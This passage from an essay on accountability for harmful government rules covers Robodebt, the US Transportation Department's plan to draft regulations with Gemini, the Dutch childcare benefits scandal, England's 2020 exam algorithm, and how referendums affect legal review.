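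In early 2015, as officials from both departments prepared the proposal for Cabinet, Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he knew averaging would be central to it and meant to mislead them. He later testified that he had crafted the changes that made averaging seem to disappear from the proposal. The Cabinet committee on spending approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, based on a paper that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

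The two inquiries disagreed about how far Withnell's deception went. The Royal Commission found that he knew what the Cabinet paper left out and did not correct it. The anti-corruption investigators were not satisfied that he intended to mislead Cabinet, because two colleagues might have persuaded him by late February that the scheme needed no new law. That is a real possibility, but believing the scheme was lawful would not justify lying to the department that disagreed.

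In late 2015 and again in 2016, one of the officials whom Withnell had misled asked Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, whether the department should warn its minister that the scheme might need legislation. By the end of 2016, newspapers were reporting many complaints about false debts. In January 2017, Human Services paused the scheme to make improvements, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry.

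Wilson left the 2014 advice out of her department's first response to the Ombudsman. The department's second response, on 1 March 2017, contained three false assurances: that Human Services had changed its plans for averaging after Social Services objected, that Social Services had then dropped its view that the law had to change, and that the 2014 advice had concerned a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson knew these statements were misleading. The department also had newer advice supporting the scheme, but the Royal Commission found that this advice was wrong and that its author had been under pressure.

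In April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the scheme resumed. It continued until shortly after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told ministers in September 2019 that aspects of averaging were unlawful. Nobody knows for certain what the Ombudsman would have done with the full file, but an honest answer in early 2017 could have spared people more than two years of false debts.

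Social Services had another chance to stop when, according to Lawyers Weekly, it obtained advice on averaging from Clayton Utz, an outside law firm. The firm's draft was unfavourable, and the department never asked for a final version. At a hearing, the Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, asked a departmental lawyer whether that was simply what happened to unwelcome drafts, and the lawyer said yes. Lawyers Weekly also reports that the Royal Commission criticised the two departments' lawyers for not sharing their advice.

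A department that leaves bad news in draft can truthfully say that it holds no final advice against a scheme. An inquiry should therefore treat anyone who read the draft, or who knew it existed and chose not to read it, as having been warned.

### What happened to the officials

In a sealed part of its report, the Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The table shows the results for four of them. A secretary is the civil servant in charge of a department.

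| Official | Position | Royal Commission's finding | Anti-corruption finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell | General manager, Human Services | Knew that the Cabinet paper hid averaging and did not correct it | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |
| Serena Wilson | Deputy secretary, Social Services | Knowingly misled the Ombudsman | Serious corrupt conduct, for misleading the Ombudsman |
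| Catherine Halbert | Senior official, Social Services | Knowingly engaged in conduct that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell | Secretary, Human Services | Took no real action when told that the scheme might be illegal | No corrupt conduct |

The investigators also cleared Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services, and Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet and later became prime minister.

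In June 2024 the anti-corruption body declined to investigate, and more than 1,200 people complained. Its official watchdog found that the body's head should have stayed out of that decision because of a close association with one of the six. A new investigation began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner, with a former High Court judge as chief adviser, according to Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. The investigators questioned more than 40 witnesses and published these findings in March 2026.

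Nobody will be prosecuted as a result of the investigation. The investigators concluded, on the balance of probabilities, that Withnell and Wilson had acted corruptly, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The most damaging evidence was what the two had told the investigators, and prosecutors cannot use those answers against them in a criminal trial. The procedure therefore gave the public a fuller explanation of Robodebt but made punishment less likely. Those investigating other harmful rules will face the same choice and should decide early whether they mainly want officials to talk or want evidence for a trial.

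A separate disciplinary investigation, which ended in September 2024, found that 12 of the 16 public servants it examined, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct. Some of those still in government jobs were fined or demoted, but nobody was dismissed, and people who had already left could not be penalised in these ways. Campbell had resigned from her A$900,000 post at the Defence Department in July 2023, a day after she was suspended without pay.

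The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare groups, said the anti-corruption findings would be "devastating" for victims (ACOSS, 2026). Its disappointment is understandable, given how differently the two inquiries treated Campbell. The Klaxon quotes the Royal Commission's finding that she "did nothing of substance" when exposed to information about the scheme's illegality. But a manager can fail badly without the dishonesty or improper purpose that the corruption findings against Withnell and Wilson depended on.

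Corruption law thus works well against an official who knowingly lies, but much less well against one who deliberately avoids finding out the truth. Disciplinary rules lose most of their force once that official resigns. An inquiry judging a head of department should ask the second of the four questions directly, and should not clear the person of responsibility just because they were not corrupt.

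### A draft in 20 minutes

Several officials knew about the defect in Robodebt, and the scheme survived because some of them hid it. An AI-drafted regulation could contain a defect that nobody knows about, because nobody thought the text through before the AI wrote it.

The US Department of Transportation's plan to write regulations with Gemini makes this a practical concern. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, had told colleagues "it shouldn't take you more than 20 minutes" to get a draft rule from the model. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do most of the work and seemed unworried about hallucinations, the false statements language models sometimes produce, because employees would catch them. One employee took this to mean that "our jobs would be to proofread this machine product." Mike Horton, the department's former acting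 chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

Proofreading is the wrong kind of check for a safety rule. It can catch a false citation or a missing word, but the dangerous mistake may be a requirement that was never included, such as a brake inspection after a repair, and nothing in a fluent draft shows that it is missing. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, objects that such a plan has the model making decisions, not just helping with them. This criticism is fair if staff first see the policy choices in Gemini's draft, but much weaker if engineers and lawyers have already settled those choices and use the model to write them up.

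The department has since issued an AI policy, dated 26 August 2026, that requires a "qualified and responsible employee" to review and validate the results when staff use AI for a "final DOT action document" (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026). The requirement is sensible, but the policy doesn't define the employee's qualifications or what validation involves. It also leaves open whether a proposed rule counts as a final action document. This matters because the department has usually committed itself to most of a proposal by the time the rule is final.

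The policy is stricter about staff disputes. Lawyers must make sure that nobody treats AI output as an independent finding of fact when, for example, the department disciplines an employee. The policy has no equivalent requirement for the facts behind a safety regulation.

Under another provision, the department automatically destroys prompts and outputs after seven days unless staff move them into an official filing system as records. This could make an inquiry much harder. The public often has 30 or 60 days to comment on a proposed rule, so if a commenter spots a strange requirement in the fifth week, the prompt that produced it may already be gone. An official who wants to be able to defend a rule should file the prompts and drafts on the day they are made.

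The published policy ends with Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's signature, and the effective date just above it reads "JULY XX, 2026". The slip is trivial, but it shows how easily a document can pass through several offices and be signed with an obvious blank in it.

As far as is publicly known, the department has not identified any regulation in force as Gemini's work, and nobody has sued to overturn one on that ground. In the closest lawsuit, filed in October 2025, the nonprofit Democracy Forward sued four other federal bodies for failing to hand over documents about AI in rulemaking (Mintz, 2025). Other agencies are moving in the same direction as the department. The Treasury has reported a tool that can pick out regulations to rescind and draft the paperwork, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*. Skerry (2026), writing for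 the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that the federal government should keep AI out of rulemaking.

Former federal officials have warned that courts may overturn rules made with AI, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. Jones and Ünel's *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?* examines whether an agency that relies on AI can satisfy administrative law. In 1983 the US Supreme Court overturned the Transportation Department's decision to scrap a rule on airbags and automatic seatbelts, because the department had not explained why it rejected requiring airbags alone. An official who signs a Gemini draft needs to be able to give that sort of explanation. If Gemini also wrote the explanation, a court may find the text adequate even though no official ever held the reasons it gives.

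### What would make a signature meaningful

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about charges at livestock yards, the US Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear". The Secretary of Agriculture could let assistants sift the evidence but had to consider it before setting the charges. Five years later, in the same dispute, the Court held that judges should not question the Secretary about how he had reached his decision. American courts therefore usually assume that an official read the material before signing, but a public inquiry can ask how long the official had the draft and what they changed.

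It is easiest to establish whether officials had time to check a draft. Suppose Gemini produces a draft in 20 minutes with 100 factual claims and citations. If a specialist needs ten minutes to verify each one, checking the draft takes nearly 17 hours. An office that gets ten such drafts a week needs more than four specialists checking them full time. The Transportation Department's staff of 57,000 shrank by almost 4,000 in the year from January 2025, according to ProPublica, so faster drafting could easily mean that each draft gets less checking. The officials behind Robodebt also worked in a hurry, on a timetable that Information Age describes as "rushed and unrealistic".

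The reviewer also needs something to compare the draft with. For a tax or benefit rule, this means the rule's objective, at least one serious alternative and a breakdown of who loses under each option. For a regulation, staff should write down the main policy choices before they use the model, so they can see whether the draft departs from those choices.

Working out a few cases by hand is a quick and powerful test. An official who had tried Robodebt on one person with half a year's work would have found the false debt in minutes. The reviewer should do this before seeing the machine's answer, since people find it hard to disagree with a number they have already seen. The cases should include people whom an average hides, such as seasonal workers or claimants with no income.

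An agency can also test its reviewers by planting errors in some of the drafts, such as a wrong threshold or a missing exemption, and counting how many they catch. The approval rate alone isn't enough, because reviewers may approve 200 drafts in a row either because the drafts are excellent or because nobody is reading them. If the reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the managers know that the check doesn't work and are responsible for any errors it misses afterwards.

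None of this helps unless the reviewer can refuse to approve the rule. That power is real only if someone else must deal with the objection before the rule goes ahead, and the reviewer can object without losing their job. The final approval should record what the official checked, what they left unchecked and whose advice they relied on, both to protect careful officials and to expose careless ones.

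### Suing an official

An injured person will seldom get money from an official, even one who is plainly to blame. In the United States, qualified immunity usually protects officials from such lawsuits unless an earlier case had facts so similar that any reasonable official would have known the conduct was illegal. The doctrine is meant to keep fear of lawsuits from making officials timid.

Immunity protects officials most when a practice is new. The first official to approve a harmful AI-proposed benefit formula can point out that no court has condemned one before. The appeals court's ruling in the Michigan case left open whether the notices were constitutional, so it gave officials at the next agency little warning. An inquiry should not treat immunity as a finding that the official behaved properly.

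Federal officials are even better protected from lawsuits. The Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue them personally for violating the Constitution. If they are sued for negligence at work, the government generally replaces them as the defendant under a 1988 statute, and the government is immune for policy judgements. A person injured because of a badly drafted federal safety rule would therefore be unlikely to win damages from the official who signed it.

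Australia, Britain and other common-law countries have a claim called misfeasance in public office. The claimant must show that an official abused a public power, either intending to harm someone or knowing that the act was unlawful and likely to cause harm. Reckless indifference to those facts can be enough, but carelessness is not. In *Northern Territory v Mengel* (1995), inspectors restricted the movement of a family's cattle without legal authority, and the family lost money. Australia's High Court refused damages for misfeasance because the inspectors had not known they lacked the power.

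Robodebt fits the claim better, since some officials had seen legal advice against averaging. The victims' lawyers alleged misfeasance when they reopened their class action after the Royal Commission. The government settled, so no court ruled on the allegation. Taxpayers are paying more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

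Misfeasance would be much harder to prove against an official who approved a Gemini draft without reading it closely, because that official may not have known that anything was wrong. A claimant would have a better chance if the official knew that drafts of this kind often contained serious errors, realised that this one could hurt people and signed it unread. Even then, a court might treat the official's conduct as negligence rather than misfeasance.

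### Junior staff

The people who handled Robodebt complaints did not choose income averaging and could not stop it. Punishing staff in that position would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next scheme, because their replacements would have the same instructions and software. It would also give their managers somebody to blame.

Investigators also need junior staff to talk, because junior staff often see the harm first. Colleen Taylor, who worked at Human Services, tried to raise concerns about Robodebt inside the department in 2017. She later testified to the Royal Commission and received a national honour in 2024. In July 2026, a staff member at Services Australia, as Human Services is now called, alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). If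 the allegation is true, such treatment will discourage her colleagues from speaking up about the next bad rule.

Junior rank is not a complete defence. A caseworker who invents evidence, deletes complaints or lies to an investigator has made her own choice. Professionals can refuse more easily than clerks can, so a government lawyer who changes an opinion under pressure deserves some blame, though less than the person applying the pressure. Fear of losing a job reduces the blame for staying silent about a suspected fault, but it is a much weaker excuse for helping to conceal a known one.

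At the Transportation Department, the danger is that the last person to read a draft will be held responsible for it. The department's AI policy describes an approach in which "personnel are held accountable for AI-assisted outcomes". If a junior lawyer has one afternoon to validate a draft generated in 20 minutes because the general counsel wants it at the White House within 30 days, the lawyer should answer for the errors an afternoon's reading could catch, and the general counsel should answer for the rest.

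## Judging ministers and parliaments

In a parliamentary system, the official who signs a rule ultimately reports to a minister. Under the principle of ministerial responsibility, the minister answers to parliament for everything the department does, including things the minister never knew about. The minister therefore has to explain a harmful rule in public, but may have done nothing wrong and may well keep the job.

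### Explaining and resigning

In Britain, ministerial accountability is a convention, not a law. According to the Institute for Government's *Ministerial accountability*, a minister must always explain what happened and may have to apologise or put things right, but people expect a resignation only when something has gone seriously wrong. The prime minister decides whether the minister goes. Even a vote of no confidence in a single minister has no formal effect.

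A few ministers have resigned over what their officials did. Thomas Dugdale, the agriculture minister, resigned in 1954 after officials treated a landowner unfairly in the Crichel Down affair, although according to the Institute he knew nothing about it. He told the House of Commons that he had to accept responsibility for his officials' mistakes because he took full credit for their successes. Ministers have been more strongly expected to resign for misleading parliament, as Amber Rudd did in 2018 after giving a committee wrong information about targets for removing illegal immigrants. A minister may therefore be more likely to have to resign for describing a policy wrongly than for having a bad one.

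An inquiry should separate the duty to explain from the duty to resign, because a resignation can make an explanation harder to get. A minister who has left no longer answers parliament's questions about the department, and the successor can truthfully say that it all happened before they took office. Civil servants can't easily explain in the minister's place. They appear before British parliamentary committees as representatives of their minister, so an official who takes the blame has little chance to say publicly what the minister asked for.

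### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. For years it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopped their payments and demanded the earlier ones back. Families fell into debt, couples divorced and some parents lost custody of their children, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The government has compensated 44,000 people. The newspaper NRC reports that at least 20,000 of them were not victims, but in the Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a minister called the newspaper's account incorrect and incomplete.

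A risk-scoring model played a part in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but most of the decisions that led to it did not require a computer. The House of Representatives' inquiry report, *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), gives the fullest account of those decisions.

The first mistake was in the law. In 2004 the Council of State, which advises on legislation, recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax office depart from the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, arguing in effect that an office making so many payments had to work like a machine. Members of parliament (MPs) drafted an amendment to add a similar clause but never voted on it. The resulting law was strict about recovering overpayments, but it did not say that a small error cancelled a parent's whole entitlement.

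The tax office itself added the rule that parents who had not paid their own share of the childcare bill must repay their entire allowance. In 2009 it asked the government's lawyer how to treat these parents. The lawyer recommended looking at each case and reducing the allowance, but called a stricter reading "arguable". The office chose the stricter reading without consulting politicians, and later applied it to parents who had made administrative errors, such as leaving out a signature.

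Suppose a mother received an allowance of €10,000 for the year and had to contribute €1,000 herself, but could prove that she had paid only €900. The tax office would have demanded all €10,000 back. Reclaiming only the missing contribution would have cost her €100. Cutting her allowance by 10%, in proportion to her shortfall, would have cost her €1,000, and a law professor told the inquiry that the courts would have accepted that reduction.

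The courts could have stopped this, but the Council of State, which is also the country's highest administrative court, upheld the "all or nothing" approach until October 2019. Officials could then tell ministers that the law left them no choice, although the office had chosen this reading of the law and gone to court to have it confirmed.

Later, in 2013, after a Bulgarian gang had obtained benefits using fake Dutch addresses, the tax office expanded its use of a self-learning model that picked out suspicious applications for staff to check. The Dutch data protection authority found the model discriminatory because one of its indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch citizenship. Whoever chose and approved that indicator should answer for the discrimination. But the model only selected people for checks, so removing the indicator would have spread the checks more fairly but would not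 have reduced the €10,000 demand.

Officials also picked out families without the model. When they suspected a childcare provider of fraud, they stopped the allowances of all its customers before looking at individual cases. Senior officials spoke of an "80% wrong/20% correct" approach, accepting that some innocent parents would suffer, but had no data to support those figures. The office received €25 million a year for extra checks and had to recover that amount by cutting incorrect payments, which gave it a reason to keep finding errors.

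Parents whom the office considered malicious or grossly negligent could not get a repayment plan based on their income. The mother in the example would have had to pay about €417 a month for two years, and might have lost her car or home if she fell behind. The office put 25,000 to 35,000 people in this category between 2012 and 2019. In a later random check, 94% of the classifications were unjustified by present-day criteria.

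### What the ministers knew

Two ministries shared responsibility for the allowance. Finance ran the tax office, and Social Affairs was in charge of childcare policy. The inquiry questioned the ministers under oath and compared their answers with the files.

| Minister | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Frans Weekers, Finance, until early 2014 | In late 2012, officials warned of far-reaching consequences if parents at one suspect agency had to repay every year's allowance | First wanted only their unpaid contributions, then accepted full recovery after a court allowed it |
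| Lodewijk Asscher, Social Affairs, 2012–2017 | In 2013, officials called full repayment a very severe penalty for parents whom providers had misled, and victims later wrote to him | Worked on a new way of funding childcare, which the next government abandoned |
| Eric Wiebes, Finance, 2014–2017 | In late 2014, officials said the approach could cause serious financial problems and suggested reclaiming only unpaid contributions | Agreed, but let the matter drop when officials at Social Affairs opposed a change |
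| Menno Snel, Finance, 2017–2019 | In June 2019, he learned that the office had wrongly treated parents in one large case as potential fraudsters, and that summer he heard of similar cases | Decided to compensate the first group, but let forced collection continue for the others until MPs insisted on stopping it in November |

None of these warnings required a minister to understand a model. Weekers had a court ruling to support him, which is a good excuse for an official but a weaker one for a minister, who can propose a change in the law. He did not press Asscher to change it, and Asscher referred MPs to Finance when they asked about parents facing high demands. Responsibility was diffused because each man could point to the other's ministry.

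Weekers and Wiebes should bear less blame for the labelling of parents as malicious than for the full repayments, which they knew about and allowed to continue. The inquiry found that officials had told them little about how the tax office applied the label. Both men complained of a "layer of loam" in the office that stopped bad news from reaching them.

Weekers resigned over a different matter, after a long debate in the House about a new bank account rule that had delayed many people's benefits.

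### What parliament did

The first inquiry said that cabinet and parliament should accept responsibility for an inflexible law, although the Dutch House of Representatives had not asked it to investigate the House's own role. A second inquiry examined that role in the House's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and law", 2024). It found that MPs had passed poor laws, failed to repair them and pushed for tougher action on fraud. It also blamed the cabinet, the tax office and the courts, and warned that the same thing could happen again.

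Not all MPs were careless. In 2010 the House passed a motion asking the government to reclaim money from fraudulent childminding agencies rather than from parents who had acted in good faith. A minister replied that the law made the parents liable. The House therefore knew about the problem nine years before the policy ended, and it had the power to change the law.

Parliament's best excuse is that the government often gave it incomplete, late or false information. In 2017, less than a month after the national ombudsman had criticised the tax office's treatment of several hundred families, Wiebes told MPs there was no evidence that the parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later called his answer idiotic. Even so, MPs and journalists eventually brought out the facts and stopped the forced collection by asking questions.

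### Elections as a sanction

The whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, which Dutch News called "a gesture intended to show responsibility" (*Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021). An election was due in March anyway, and most ministers stayed on as caretakers. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party, the VVD, then won 34 of the 150 seats, one more than before. The same four parties formed the next government, again under Rutte. The Socialist Party, which had collected parents' cases and pressed the government over them, fell from 14 seats to 9.

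Wiebes, by then minister of economic affairs, left the government at once, and Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party. But for most of the other politicians, the resignation fits Dennis Thompson's complaint that leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer little for it.

The result doesn't show that voters approved of what had happened to the parents. Voters have one vote with which to judge everything a government has done, and this election took place during a pandemic. The victims were also too few to decide the result. A seat took about 70,000 votes, so even if all 44,000 people who received compensation had been able to vote and had chosen the same party, they would not have won it a seat on their own.

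Nor was it obvious whom to punish. The tax office chose the harsh reading a year before Rutte first took office. Labour had governed with the VVD during the worst years but was in opposition by 2021. Voters also had to decide three years before the second inquiry reported. (Whether voters can themselves share the blame for a rule is a separate moral question.)

In the Dutch case, the threat of hostile questions in parliament helped the parents more than elections did. Elections may even have contributed to the harm. Politicians competed to look tough on fraud, and for years defending people whom the government called fraudsters seemed to win few votes. An inquiry should therefore not treat a government's re-election as voters' judgment of a rule, or count on the next election to punish those responsible.

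### England's exam algorithm

In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams in England because of the pandemic. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to produce grades without them and to standardise the grades across schools. Teachers proposed a grade for each pupil and ranked the pupils in each subject. For large groups, Ofqual's model did not use the proposed grades. It took the school's results from previous years, adjusted them for how well the current pupils had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades to pupils in rank order.

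Suppose a school has 20 chemistry pupils, and its past results suggest 2 As, 6 Bs, 8 Cs and 4 Ds. If its teachers think five pupils deserve an A this year, the top two in the ranking get an A and the other three get a B. Nothing those three have done can change this, because the model makes no allowance for an unusually good year.

Nearly 40% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government let pupils have the grades their teachers had proposed if those were higher. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

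The software did what people had designed it to do, although the phrase suggests that it went wrong by itself. When the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) questioned him, Williamson agreed that the model favoured consistent results over fairness to individuals. He had asked for standardisation, though he said that teachers' unions and head teachers had wanted it too. Ofqual designed the method. The main fault was therefore in the objective, which Williamson and Ofqual shared, and in Ofqual's belief that a school's past results could predict a pupil's grade.

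Ofqual's chief regulator, Sally Collier, and the education department's top civil servant, Jonathan Slater, left that August. The Institute for Government says they left under pressure from the government, before parliament had received a clear account of who was responsible. Williamson stayed until September 2021. He gave his long account under oath five years after the results, when he could no longer lose the post over it.

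### Writing a harsh rule and approving a machine's

Members of the Dutch parliament have little excuse for leaving the hardship clause out of the law they passed. They could read the whole law, an expert body had told them what was missing, and they needed no technical knowledge to ask what would happen to a parent who made a mistake. They are less to blame for the "all or nothing" reading, at least before they learned of it, because they did not write it.

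If a parliament voted on a benefit formula proposed by an AI system, its members could read the formula, but they couldn't rerun the simulation behind it or see which families the simulation had left out. They would therefore be less to blame than the developer for a hidden defect. They would still answer for passing a rule that nobody independent had tested, and ministers would answer for any bad test results they had kept from parliament.

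MPs can also limit the damage from defects they can't find. A hardship clause lets an official correct an absurd result when someone reports one, so it works even if nobody in parliament understands the model. Exceptions do slow down a mass system, as the Dutch cabinet argued, but refusing them proved much more expensive. A hardship clause would help less with a tax schedule that harms people indirectly, for instance by lowering the prices they get for what they sell. Parliament could give such a schedule an expiry date and require the government to publish who has gained and lost before renewing it.

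Lack of expertise becomes a weaker excuse the longer it lasts. A parliament that keeps voting on machine-designed rules but won't pay anyone to examine them has chosen to remain unable to test them. The second Dutch inquiry recommended better information and more support for MPs.

### Whether responsibility rises with rank

People who think the most senior person should carry the most responsibility can point out that ministers set objectives, control budgets and can propose new laws. Ministers also sought the job and claim the credit when things go well. The Institute for Government quotes Rudd as saying that the government's mistakes required the home secretary to resign "irrespective of my own mistakes".

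The usual reply is that no minister can supervise a whole department, let alone audit a statistical model. Williamson made a version of this argument. His expert advisers on exams worked at Ofqual, which kept assuring him that its system was right, and he received the detailed results only the day before publication. He thought Ofqual's whole board would have resigned if he had scrapped the model.

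But Williamson was warned about the model without having to audit it. On 10 July 2020, about a month before the A-level results, Jon Coles, the head of England's largest group of academy schools, wrote to him that it would be unfair. Coles explained that results vary too much from year to year for a school's past results to give accurate grades. Williamson told the inquiry that he had understood this and had asked his advisers and a junior minister to challenge Ofqual. According to Tes' *Williamson admits ‘many mistakes’ made in DfE Covid response* (2025), Coles says Williamson also told him that Coles might be right but it was too late. Williamson doesn't remember saying so, but accepts that the government should have changed the system in response to the warning.

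The minister's mistake was to rely on the body that had built the model to say whether it worked. He could have asked somebody else to run it on an earlier year, when pupils had sat real exams, and count the wrong grades. Any minister can order such a test without knowing how to carry it out.

The Royal Commission on Robodebt applied a similar standard to Scott Morrison. He had seen advice that the scheme would need new legislation, then took a proposal to Cabinet stating that it needed none. The commission found that he should have asked what had changed. Morrison rejects that finding, and officials had certainly hidden a good deal, but he needed no knowledge of software to ask that question.

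Ministers therefore have more to explain and repair because of their rank, but their blame still depends on what they knew, could have asked and had the power to change. A minister could not have discovered the diabetes error in the Arkansas home-care software by asking sensible questions. A minister in charge of such a programme would not deserve blame for the error, but would have to explain it to parliament and restore people's care hours as soon as it was discovered.

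## What a popular vote changes in law

A minister who expects criticism of a machine-designed rule could put it to a referendum first. If voters approve it and it then harms people, the minister, the officials and the developer will all cite the result in their defence. In most countries the vote gives the rule itself little protection, because courts test it against the constitution much as they would a law from the legislature. France is an important exception and Switzerland a partial one. A vote can also supply legal authority that the minister lacked, and it can lead a court to examine the voters' purposes instead of those of the people who designed the rule.

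### Rules that voters could not save

In 1962 Colorado's voters chose between two plans for dividing seats in the state legislature. Amendment 8 would have based both houses on population. Amendment 7 did this only for the lower house and largely kept the old Senate districts, under which one senator represented 127,520 people and another 17,481. Amendment 7 won by 305,700 votes to 172,725. Voters in every county preferred it, including those in the Denver area whom it left underrepresented in the Senate. A trial court upheld the plan, saying that the idea of voters discriminating against themselves "appalls rather than convinces."

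The US Supreme Court struck the plan down. Chief Justice Earl Warren explained in *Lucas v. Colorado General Assembly* (1964) that the right to an equally weighted vote belongs to each person, so a majority cannot give it up on someone else's behalf. If a plan violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, the voters' approval is "without federal constitutional significance". It also did not matter that unhappy residents could collect signatures for another ballot measure.

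Warren also doubted that Colorado's voters had deliberately chosen an unequal Senate. Under the old system, each Denver voter had to pick eight senators and 17 representatives from a long ballot. Amendment 8 would have kept most of that arrangement, so some people may have voted for Amendment 7 just to get rid of it. The same doubt would arise if a government put an AI-proposed tax schedule on the ballot together with a popular rebate.

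In 1964, California's voters approved Proposition 14, which barred the state from limiting owners' freedom to refuse to sell or rent a home to anyone they chose. This overrode two state laws against racial discrimination as they applied to housing. In *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with California's highest court that the measure was unconstitutional. The Court did not dispute that a state could remain neutral about private discrimination. But Proposition 14 did more than repeal the old laws. It made a right to discriminate part of the state's basic policy, which would encourage landlords to use it.

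A rights violation can also continue because voters reject a law that would help fix it. In June 2021, 51.6% of Swiss voters rejected a stricter law on carbon dioxide emissions. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland*, an association of older women, whom heatwaves put at particular risk, argued that the country was doing too little about climate change. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held, by 16 votes to one, that Switzerland had violated the right to respect for private and family life because its climate rules had serious gaps, including the lack of a calculated limit on its remaining emissions. The judges reasoned that democracy requires respect for the law, which courts have to check, as well as the will of the majority. By the same logic, a government that asked voters to repair a harmful benefit formula, and lost, could still be violating the rights of the people the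 formula harmed.

A vote also does not make a proposal lawful if it reached the ballot unlawfully. In April 2026 Virginia's voters approved, by 1,604,276 votes to 1,499,393, an amendment that let the legislature redraw the state's congressional districts. Virginia's constitution requires the legislature to approve an amendment twice, with a lower-house election between the two approvals. The state's Supreme Court held that the legislature had not followed the required process, and threw out the result. Justice Kelsey wrote in *Scott v. McDougle* (2026) that the size of the majority "plays no role" in such a case. The state had earlier insisted that the court wait until after the referendum, so it could hardly argue afterwards that the referendum had settled the matter. The judges divided four to three, and the state had spent $5.2 million on the election, according to Axios' *Virginia Supreme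 Court throws out redistricting referendum results* (2026).

### Where a vote does protect a rule

In 1962 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, wanted voters to elect future presidents directly. The normal procedure for changing the constitution required both houses of parliament to agree first, and the Senate opposed the change. De Gaulle skipped that step and called a referendum, in which 62% of voters said yes. The president of the Senate then asked the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, to strike the change down.

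The Council replied that the constitution let it review laws that parliament had passed, but not laws that the people had adopted in a referendum, which were "the direct expression of national sovereignty". It therefore never decided whether de Gaulle had acted lawfully. The complaint was much like the one in Virginia, since both concerned a step that politicians had skipped before the vote, but the two courts gave opposite answers.

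A French government could shield an AI-designed benefit formula from constitutional review by having voters approve it in a referendum. The Constitutional Council confirmed in 2014 that people cannot get a referendum law reviewed by raising the issue in an ordinary lawsuit. Since 2019 people have been able to claim compensation from the French state for an unconstitutional law, but only after the Council has ruled it unconstitutional, which it will not do for a law passed by referendum. However, parliament can amend or repeal such a law like any other statute, and since 2000 the Council has been willing to hear some complaints about a referendum's arrangements before the vote.

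Swiss courts must apply federal statutes even when they conflict with the constitution. This rule protects a statute whether or not anyone voted on it. The usual justification is that citizens can force a referendum on any new federal statute by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days, so a law that survives has at least their tacit consent. But Swiss courts must also apply international law, and have sometimes refused to apply a statute that violated the European Convention on Human Rights.

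Swiss cantonal laws have no such protection. In December 2005, 86% of voters in the canton of Obwalden approved an income tax whose rates fell for people earning more than 300,000 francs. The Federal Supreme Court struck it down in 2007 because the constitution requires the state to tax people according to their ability to pay. If an AI planner had designed the same schedule, its simulations and the 86% vote would not have prevented the court from striking it down.

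### Why a referendum is not a delegation

A company in Eastlake, Ohio, applied to rezone eight acres of its industrial land so it could build an apartment block. While the application was pending, the city's voters amended the charter to require that any such change also win 55% of the vote in a referendum. The city council approved the rezoning, but the referendum fell short of 55%. The company argued that the city had handed lawmaking power to its voters without giving them any standards to follow. Ohio's Supreme Court agreed, worried that the outcome would depend on the public's whims.

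In *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that all governmental power comes from the people, who can keep some of it when they create a legislature. Voters who use this reserved power act for themselves rather than as delegates, so they need no standards to guide them. The majority added that a city council offers no firmer guarantee of consistent standards than voters do.

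Voters in a state with similar powers could therefore adopt an AI system's tax table without a guiding principle like the one Congress must give an agency. They also would not have to explain their choice, as an agency must, so a challenger would have to attack the table's results. In *Eastlake*, the U.S. Supreme Court left room for such a challenge, because voter approval would not make a zoning restriction valid if it was arbitrary and had no connection with public welfare.

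The reasoning covers only decisions that the people as a whole make for themselves. The Court distinguished two older cases in which cities let the owners of two-thirds of the nearby property fix building lines or block homes for the elderly. Letting only landlords vote on a city's housing formula would look more like those cases. If a ballot measure allowed an agency or vendor to change the formula every year, the voters would have delegated those later changes.

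Justice John Paul Stevens dissented in *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises, Inc.* because he thought the talk of town meetings obscured the real issue of whether the city had treated one property owner fairly. His objection is serious when thousands of people vote on one company's eight acres. It has less force against a benefit formula for a whole state, unless a clause in the formula singles out a few identifiable people.

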